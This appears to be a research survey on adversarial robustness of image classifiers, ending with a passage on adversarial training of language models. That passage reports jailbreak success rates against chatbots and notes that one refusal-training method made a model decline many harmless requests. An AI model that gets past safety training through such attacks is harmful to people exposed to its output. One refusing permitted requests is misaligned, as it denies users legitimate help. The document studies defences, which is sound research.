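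A mathematical proof of robustness does not avoid the problem, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, even on images where the answer should change. One network came with a proof that it classifies 87% of test digits correctly under any change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

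Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε fully solves this. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest one that shows a different class. If the network is robust only up to a budget below ε*, it can still fail on images outside that budget that show the original object. If it is robust beyond ε*, it misclassifies the nearest image of the other class. A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by copying the label of the nearest known example.

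Ordinary tests on MNIST do not reveal excessive robustness because the digits are centred and straightened, so the in-between shapes that confuse a network may never appear. A network can also rely on patterns that are robust but have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even under attacks with ε = 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

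An ε of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these figures don't apply directly to photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an example in which 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Tests with people by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that some images no longer fit their labels even at 8/255. This matters more as scores rise, because a network can then raise its score by predicting the original label for images it no longer fits.

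### How close are robust networks to human vision?

Adversarial training forces a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which might lead it to use the same features as people. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by comparing the last hidden layers of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Let R(x) be that layer's outputs for an image x. As in Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment, they changed one photograph, x₁, until its outputs matched those of another, x₂:

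minimise over δ ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

The result looked like x₂ with the robust network, but with the ordinary network it often still looked like x₁, even though the network's outputs for it nearly matched those for x₂. The robust network also gave images resembling x₂ when the search started from random noise, and when x₂ came from a class not in the training data. Its outputs therefore retain enough information to recover the main features of an image.

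The gradients were also easier to interpret. When the researchers changed an image to increase a single output of the robust network's hidden layer, the same kind of recognisable feature appeared whatever the starting image. Doing this with the ordinary network mostly produced abstract patterns or barely changed the image. The robust network's behaviour extended far beyond the perturbation budget used in training, since matching another photograph's outputs took much larger changes.

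Feather and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea by asking people to identify model metamers, which are artificial images that produce nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a real image does. If the network responds only to what people notice, people should recognise the object in the metamer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the experiment, which covered more than a dozen vision networks and 16 classes of object. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people identified them little better than chance. Adversarial training improved recognition more than any other method tried, but a gap remained between people and the networks.

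According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), how well other networks recognise a network's metamers strongly predicts how well people will. This suggests that each network has its own blind spots. When the researchers matched the activity of several networks at once, even metamers from late layers could look natural and recognisable.

Reznik and colleagues made images on which pairs of robust classifiers would disagree, to test where networks and people draw the line between classes such as "lion" and "garbage truck". To avoid images that looked like noise, they searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels directly. Ten people judged each image.

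The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 85–87% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images did no better than chance, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way. A classifier could score well above chance under this design, since one scored 86–88% in a simulation where people's choices followed its predictions.

On images designed to divide other classifiers, the same four networks agreed with people 65–72% of the time. The worst disagreements were therefore specific to the networks that the images were designed to divide, much as with metamers. Among the 17 robust models that were not used to make the images, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near natural images and does not directly determine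 where class boundaries lie elsewhere.

This is consistent with the evidence that adversarial training helps, because the study included no ordinary networks for comparison. In an earlier study on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when robust and ordinary networks disagreed, people tended to side with the robust ones. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, but that a higher leaderboard score does not reliably indicate further progress.

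Carlini and colleagues cite *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people are also vulnerable to some attacks when their time is limited. To compare people and networks fairly, researchers should therefore report how much time people had to look. People may also have individual weaknesses that nobody has found. An attacker can use a network's gradient to search for its mistakes, but has no comparable way to target one person's visual system.

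### Worst case or average case?

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single allowed perturbation causes an error, however rare such perturbations are. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how often random changes cause errors. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, take the idea from a 2018 framework by Webb and colleagues. For an image with correct label y and a chosen distribution D of altered versions, it is:

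PR = probability that the network gives label y to an image drawn at random from D

Probabilistic robustness and robust accuracy can give opposite results. Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST network had high probabilistic robustness to random noise, but it had no robust accuracy because an attacker could fool it with smaller, deliberately chosen perturbations.

Worst-case robustness is the right target when someone can search for errors. If the threat is sensor noise or bad weather, the frequency of errors matters more, and it may not be worth losing clean accuracy to prevent a failure that almost never happens by chance. However, rare failures matter in a heavily used system. If one input in a billion causes a failure, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Yet a fleet of vehicles that processes ten billion images should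 expect about ten failures. A strong attack that finds no failures is better evidence of safety than the random tests, provided the attack covers the changes the system will meet.

Measuring probabilistic robustness also requires a realistic distribution of perturbations. Small random pixel noise would almost never produce the regular stripes that mislead depth estimation, so a model could score well under such noise and still misjudge depth near a striped fence.

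Zhang and colleagues designed a training method for this target. It draws several attacked copies of each image and weights each copy in proportion to exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two copies with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally. In their experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness. It suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks because it gives less weight to the extreme cases that an attacker looks for.

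### Does robustness come with general capability?

If more capable networks became robust automatically, a higher robustness score might just reflect general progress in AI. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. For vision, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability and calculated its rank correlation with two robustness scores across 63 adversarially trained models. A rank correlation is 100% when two scores put the models in the same order and −100% when the orders are reversed.

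The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and −41.8% for accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255. ImageNet-A therefore gave almost the same ranking as ordinary accuracy, while PGD measured something different. The results were similar for language models. Scores on fixed sets of difficult or altered text had correlations of 46–82% with capability, but resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) had correlations between −28% and −43%.

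Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve, and should report these correlations for new tests. The PGD result supports treating robustness as a separate problem, but it does not show that capability makes networks fragile, because every vision model in this comparison had adversarial training. Models trained against stronger attacks could have lost more clean accuracy, which would produce the negative correlation.

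A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same researchers, objected in the comments that such correlations describe past models more than the tests themselves. Newer models may be more capable and safer because their developers worked on both. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may change with new models or training methods, but defended them as a practical starting point.

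Robustness scores on CIFAR-10 support the objection. Across eight networks that mark the main advances from 2018 to 2025, from Mądry and colleagues' network to Wu and colleagues', clean and robust accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.9. Later networks generally had more data and better training, which improved both.

Small samples make the problem worse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests of AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between general knowledge and the share of harmless records judged harmless was 0.85 for their first nine models but only 0.16 for 20. The correlation also depended on the choice of score, rising to 0.71 for the 20 models when they averaged accuracy on harmless and unsafe records.

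## Do robustness gains carry over to other perturbations, natural changes and new tasks?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Part of this gain carries over to other small pixel changes and random noise, but much less carries over to rotations, fog or photographs from new sources. Robust networks can also be a better starting point than ordinary ones for new image tasks, even though they are less accurate on the original task. This carry-over is separate from attack transferability.

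### Rotations and shifts

An L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) covers only some L2 perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.009 if it is spread evenly, which is well within the budget. If it is concentrated on a single value, it changes that value by 0.5, about 16 times the limit. A small rotation can change many pixels by large amounts, so it usually falls far outside the budget.

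Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift per image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table also includes networks trained to resist this attack. At each training step, these networks learned from whichever of ten random transformations of an image had the highest loss.

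| Images | Training | Clean | One random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten transformations | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten transformations | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

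Adversarial training on L∞ perturbations made the MNIST network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and barely helped against them on CIFAR-10. Training on rotated and shifted images worked far better.

Gradient attacks are also unreliable for rotations and shifts. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps over the angle and shift left 62.7% accuracy, while ten random guesses left 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, whereas Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks for pixel perturbations were nearly equal in height.

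### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested 48 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They kept six attacks for testing: L1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise that the attacker adjusts to cause errors. For each attack, a network's score is:

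100 × (sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. ε is on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
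| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞, ε = 8, and L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training improved robustness to new attacks, but the gains had limits. Raising the L∞ budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score but lowered the scores for L2 and unforeseen attacks. Testing only L∞ attacks would not have revealed this loss. L2 training did better, improving robustness to every unforeseen attack except fog. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and brought almost no gain.

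Some methods improved robustness without using adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's unforeseen-attack score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy. All these scores may overstate robustness, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label.

*Auto-ART* reports the same weakness in more recent tests. Across ten RobustBench models, robustness was an average of 23.5 percentage points lower when measured by the worst result from several norms instead of L∞ alone. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to models trained on L∞ attacks.

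### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their proof uses the kind of data that Tsipras and colleagues had constructed, with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. Consider two attacks on these data:

- An L∞ attack with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that together they point to the wrong class. It barely moves the strong feature.
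- An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can make changes whose absolute values add up to 2. That is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which averages 300 in the direction of the label.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 0% under the L1 attack. One that adds up the weak features has about 99.9% accuracy under the L1 attack and 0.1% under the L∞ attack.

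Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. Suppose an input's strong feature is +1 and its weak features point to −1. The input could be a positive example after the L∞ attack or a negative example after the L1 attack, and the two cases are statistically identical. Any label is wrong in one of them, so a classifier's error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, the same average it would get by always giving the same answer.

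The conflict depends on the budgets. With an L1 budget below 1, the attacker could not change the strong feature's sign, and the first classifier would resist both attacks. The proof therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but measuring its size for real images requires experiments.

### Training on several kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on several attacks at once. For each image, they ran every attack and trained on the example with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, they combined an L∞ budget of 4/255 with an L1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8.

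An attacker who could choose either norm reduced accuracy to 16.4% for the network trained only on L∞ attacks, 53.1% for the one trained only on L1 attacks, and 61.1% for the one trained on both. Against the type of attack each was trained on, the L1 network had 66.2% accuracy and the L∞ network had 71.0%. A single network that matched both of these results could have reached 66.2% against an attacker who could choose either norm, about five points more than the jointly trained network.

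MNIST was harder. A network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together kept only about half its accuracy under gradient-free attacks. It had learned thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' network, and these thresholds hid the gradient from the L1 and L2 attacks used in training.

Attackers can also combine methods, so resisting each attack separately is not enough. On CIFAR-10, combining a reduced rotation and shift with a reduced L∞ perturbation lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% for a network trained on both kinds of attack.

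*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduces multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a step for each norm at every iteration of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) compares MSD with a network that sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks. The share of images that withstood all three attacks (L1, L2 and L∞) rose from 15.2% with MSD to 18.2% with this network on CIFAR-100, and from 35.8% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100, but most images were still misclassified under at least one attack.

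In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers also have lower robust accuracy when training and testing cover all three norms.

### Training on a perceptual distance

Defenders can't list every possible attack, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norms with a distance meant to match human vision. The distance, called LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network, normalises the outputs of its layers and joins them into one long list, φ. It then measures:

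d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Training searches for the most damaging image within a fixed value of the distance d. In a study, d agreed well with how visible human participants found seven kinds of perturbation.

On ImageNet-100, the researchers tested each network against five attacks: L∞, L2, JPEG changes, spatial warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.5% with L∞ training, 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with perceptual training, which used none of these attacks.

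This is some of the best evidence that robustness carries over better when the training attack is broader. But even the perceptually trained network failed on two thirds of the images, and Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust network they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

### Adversarial distance and random noise

Random noise is a natural place to look for carry-over, because errors under noise and adversarial examples are closely related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier with a flat decision boundary, so that all errors lie in a half-space on the far side. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is:

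d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original. The formula has the same form as the certified radius in randomised smoothing.

Real boundaries are not flat, but for most images, the distance to the nearest error found with PGD was close to the prediction in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both this distance and the amount of noise needed to cause 1% error. Training on noisy images also increased both, but it raised the amount of noise more and the distance less.

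Adversarial robustness does not always carry over to random noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Noise of this size often pushes pixels past the adversarially trained network's thresholds.

### Blur, fog and contrast

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and other common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary network, a PGD-trained network and one trained with Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

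| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD-trained | Noise-trained, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

PGD training greatly improved accuracy on images with noise or glass blur but considerably reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast change, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the PGD-trained network 55.3%. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, and a robust network has learned to ignore small differences.

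Part of the harm comes from training with too large a perturbation budget ε. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tried different values of ε with a ResNet-18. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave about 74.5% accuracy, L∞ training with ε = 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual ε = 8/255 gave 73.8%. L2 training with a well-chosen budget gave 83.4%. The small L∞ budget lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by less than two points.

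These gains nearly vanished on larger images. On a corrupted version of ImageNet-100, accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with L∞ training and 48.4% with L2 training, even though the researchers had searched for the best ε.

Kireev and colleagues also found that training on random noise can beat adversarial training on common corruptions. A network trained only on noise of one strength was most accurate on images with about that much noise and less accurate on images with less. Adding the noise to only half of each batch largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above adversarial training. Someone who cares only about these corruptions therefore has little reason to prefer adversarial training, but it can be combined with other methods. Kireev and colleagues got further gains by combining AugMix with a fast version of adversarial training based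 on a perceptual distance.

### Photographs from new sources

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on images with artificial changes, such as blur and fog, and on unedited images. The unedited test sets included ImageNetV2, a newly collected replication of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

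More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so the researchers separated two measures:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet accuracy

relative robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy of the same model without the robustness method

Suppose models with 60% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 48% on the new photographs. A robust model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 52% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 4 points. If the same model would have scored 63% on the new photographs with ordinary training, its relative robustness is −11 points, and a user would be better off without the robustness method.

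On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on the new images almost perfectly, and most robustness methods did not raise accuracy beyond that prediction. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it helped only some models. Robustness to artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

Adversarial training did have a distinctive effect on video. For each clip, Taori and colleagues searched the frames around a chosen one for the frame the model was most likely to get wrong. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to people, so this resembles a small perturbation that occurs naturally. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. For ResNet-50s, however, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Predictions changed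 less from frame to frame than expected, but the loss of clean accuracy outweighed this benefit.

Ren and colleagues later found that ImageNet-A scores closely follow ordinary accuracy, which supports the same conclusion. But the 204 models are from 2020 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about large models pretrained on far more varied data.

### Accuracy on new tasks

In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset, such as ImageNet, and adapts it to a new task. The method that needs the least compute is to freeze the network and train one linear layer on the outputs of its last hidden layer. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.

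*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary ImageNet networks with networks adversarially trained against L2 perturbations on 12 new tasks, without any attacks. The table shows six of the tasks.

| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
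| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

Across all 12 tasks, the robust networks were on average 5.2 points more accurate when frozen and 0.8 points more accurate after full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, they had no clear advantage on aircraft, cars, flowers or pets. The researchers chose ε for each task using one set of runs and measured accuracy on another, so the gains don't come from picking lucky runs. Starting from robust weights also improved the detection and outlining of objects in images.

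These results seem to conflict with the usual finding that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but adversarial training raises robustness while lowering accuracy. To test this, they trained different architectures with the same budget, ε = 3. Among these robust networks, higher ImageNet accuracy again went with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy (R² = 0.97). One of them reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 with only 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary network with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

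Robust networks probably transfer better because ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict ImageNet's labels but are less useful elsewhere. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found that robust networks depend more on shape and less on texture. On ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, which keeps the shapes but changes the textures, a robust ResNet-50 had 20.1% accuracy and an ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such pictures, the robust network reached 64.2% and the ordinary one 36.1%.

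Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned 14,400 networks on six datasets. The robust networks had the largest advantage when the new task had few training images, and on SVHN and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), whose images look least like ImageNet's. L2 training with ε = 3 transferred better than L∞ training with ε = 4/255 or 8/255.

### Which budget transfers best?

The best ε depends on the new task. Salman and colleagues found that L2 budgets of 3 and 1 worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while most of the other tasks needed budgets about ten times smaller. Image size may be one reason. Enlarging a 32-by-32 image to 224 by 224 turns each pixel into 49, which multiplies L2 distances by about seven, so a network trained with a larger budget can still detect the differences between classes.

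To test this, they shrank the images from every task to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best budgets then became much more similar across tasks, although shrinking an image also removes detail.

Utrera and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 favoured smaller budgets than their other datasets, which included simple digits and characters. This seems to conflict with Salman and colleagues' result, but most of the other tasks in that study used detailed photographs. Both results fit the idea that tasks with finer detail need smaller budgets.

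### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

An adapted network may no longer resist attack, even if it is more accurate on the new task. Utrera and colleagues cite work by Shafahi and colleagues showing that robust networks lose more robustness as developers fine-tune more layers. One would expect this, since ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to resist attack.

Freezing the network preserves more robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) examined ResNets trained with labels and others trained on unlabelled images. Models that resisted attacks better on ImageNet also tended to resist them better on new tasks when only a linear layer was trained. Even so, one of the more robust models, trained with the self-supervised method MoCoV3, remained very vulnerable. Attacks computed for each image lowered its accuracy by 54% on ImageNet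 and 56% on the new tasks.

In theory, a transformer's robustness can carry over fully to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a new classification task from clean examples supplied with the input, without changing its weights. After adversarial pretraining on many tasks, it can reach the best possible robustness on tasks it has never seen. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples. The proof covers artificial Gaussian data and a simplified form of attention, so it is more a reason to test the approach on large models than evidence that it works on them.

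### What carries over

| Change | What carries over | What does not | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other norms and unforeseen attacks | Moderate gains, larger from L2 or perceptual training | L∞ training leaves networks weak against L1, and large L∞ budgets reduce carry-over | Strong; tests from 2026 agree |
| Rotations and shifts | Almost nothing from L∞ training | On MNIST, robustness gets worse | Strong for the small networks tested |
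| Common corruptions | Gains on noise and some kinds of blur on CIFAR-10 | Losses on fog and contrast; almost no overall gain on ImageNet-100 | Moderate; mostly convolutional networks from 2019–2021 |
| New photographs and video | Steadier predictions between video frames, relative to clean accuracy | Little or no gain on new photographs, and often lower accuracy overall | Strong for models up to 2020; weak for large pretrained models |
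| Accuracy on new tasks | Large gains for some frozen networks, especially with few images | Little or no gain on several tasks after full fine-tuning | Strong for ResNets; weak for transformers |
| Robustness on new tasks | Much of it can survive if the network stays frozen | It fades as developers fine-tune more layers | Moderate for ResNets; theoretical for simplified transformers |

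## Do these methods work for language models and vision-language models?

Adversarial training can work on language models if it perturbs the numbers inside the model instead of the words. Researchers first used this to make text classifiers more accurate. Since 2024 they have also used it to make chatbots refuse harmful requests more reliably, though this usually makes the chatbots somewhat less useful. The image methods apply more directly to vision-language models because these models take images as input. Researchers haven't agreed on a counterpart to the norm ball for text, so they can't measure robust accuracy as they do for image classifiers.

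### Why text has no small perturbations

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255, but can only replace a word with another word. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Swapping one token for another changes two entries by 1, so the L2 distance is always √2, whether "good" is replaced with "great" or with "bad".

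Counting changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed either. Adding "not" can reverse the judgment in a film review, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers learned in training. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, so an attack such as PGD can shift them slightly. The shifted vector usually matches no word, so nobody could carry out the same attack by typing.

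### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training and VAT to the embeddings of a recurrent network that classified documents. A single L2 budget limited the perturbation across all the embeddings in a document, and VAT again used one power iteration to find its perturbation. The network could have made any fixed budget harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

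The table gives the error on two collections of film reviews. IMDB has long reviews, 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled for training. Rotten Tomatoes has 9,596 labelled snippets of about 20 words, to which the researchers added unlabelled Amazon reviews.

| Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% | 17.9% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% | – |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% | – |
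| Adversarial | 6.21% | 16.8% |
| VAT | 5.91% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial and VAT | 6.09% | 16.6% |

On IMDB, VAT matched the best published result, and random noise gave less than half as much improvement. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) re-ran both methods and got similar results, with error rates of 6.12% for adversarial training and 5.69% for VAT. VAT also changed the word embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-nearest word to "good" to the 21st. The two words had probably been close because both fit the same places in a sentence.

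Virtual adversarial training (VAT) alone made the classifier worse on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suggested that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on a few short labelled snippets, which made the network's answers stable but less accurate.

They did not present the method as a defence, because an attacker would not normally have access to the embeddings. Later work on pretrained language models also aimed to improve accuracy. *SMART* (2019) added a VAT-style penalty during fine-tuning, mainly to prevent overfitting on tasks with little data. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trained on perturbed embeddings and raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. The stronger RoBERTa-large improved only from 88.5 to 88.8.

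### Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests

A chatbot fails by producing a harmful reply instead of a wrong label. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted the min-max objective to this case. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack shifts the request's embeddings, E(x), to make the harmful reply as likely as possible:

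δ = the shift with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i that maximises ln p(ŷ | E(x) + δ)

Apart from constant weights, training then minimises:

−ln p(y | E(x) + δ) + ln p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − ln p(normal reply | ordinary request)

The first term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful one less likely, and the third preserves the model's usefulness. The second term has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the harmful reply has a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so training can keep reducing it at the expense of the other two. When training went too far in this direction, models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers nearly eliminated the term's effect below a cutoff.

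This method is called CAT. A second version, CAPO, works without ordinary requests because it compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, which limits how far the trained model can drift. The table shows three small models before and after training. MMLU tests general knowledge, MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the last two columns summarise four text attacks.

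| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Average attack success | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 40.6% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65.0% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90.0% | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 38.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
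| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 85.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 23.8% | 77.5% |

Training against embedding shifts therefore also helped against attacks that use real text, though unevenly. Mistral resisted most of the attacks but failed on 77.5% of harmful requests under one of them. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. An attacker who tried every method on every request could also succeed more often than the last column shows.

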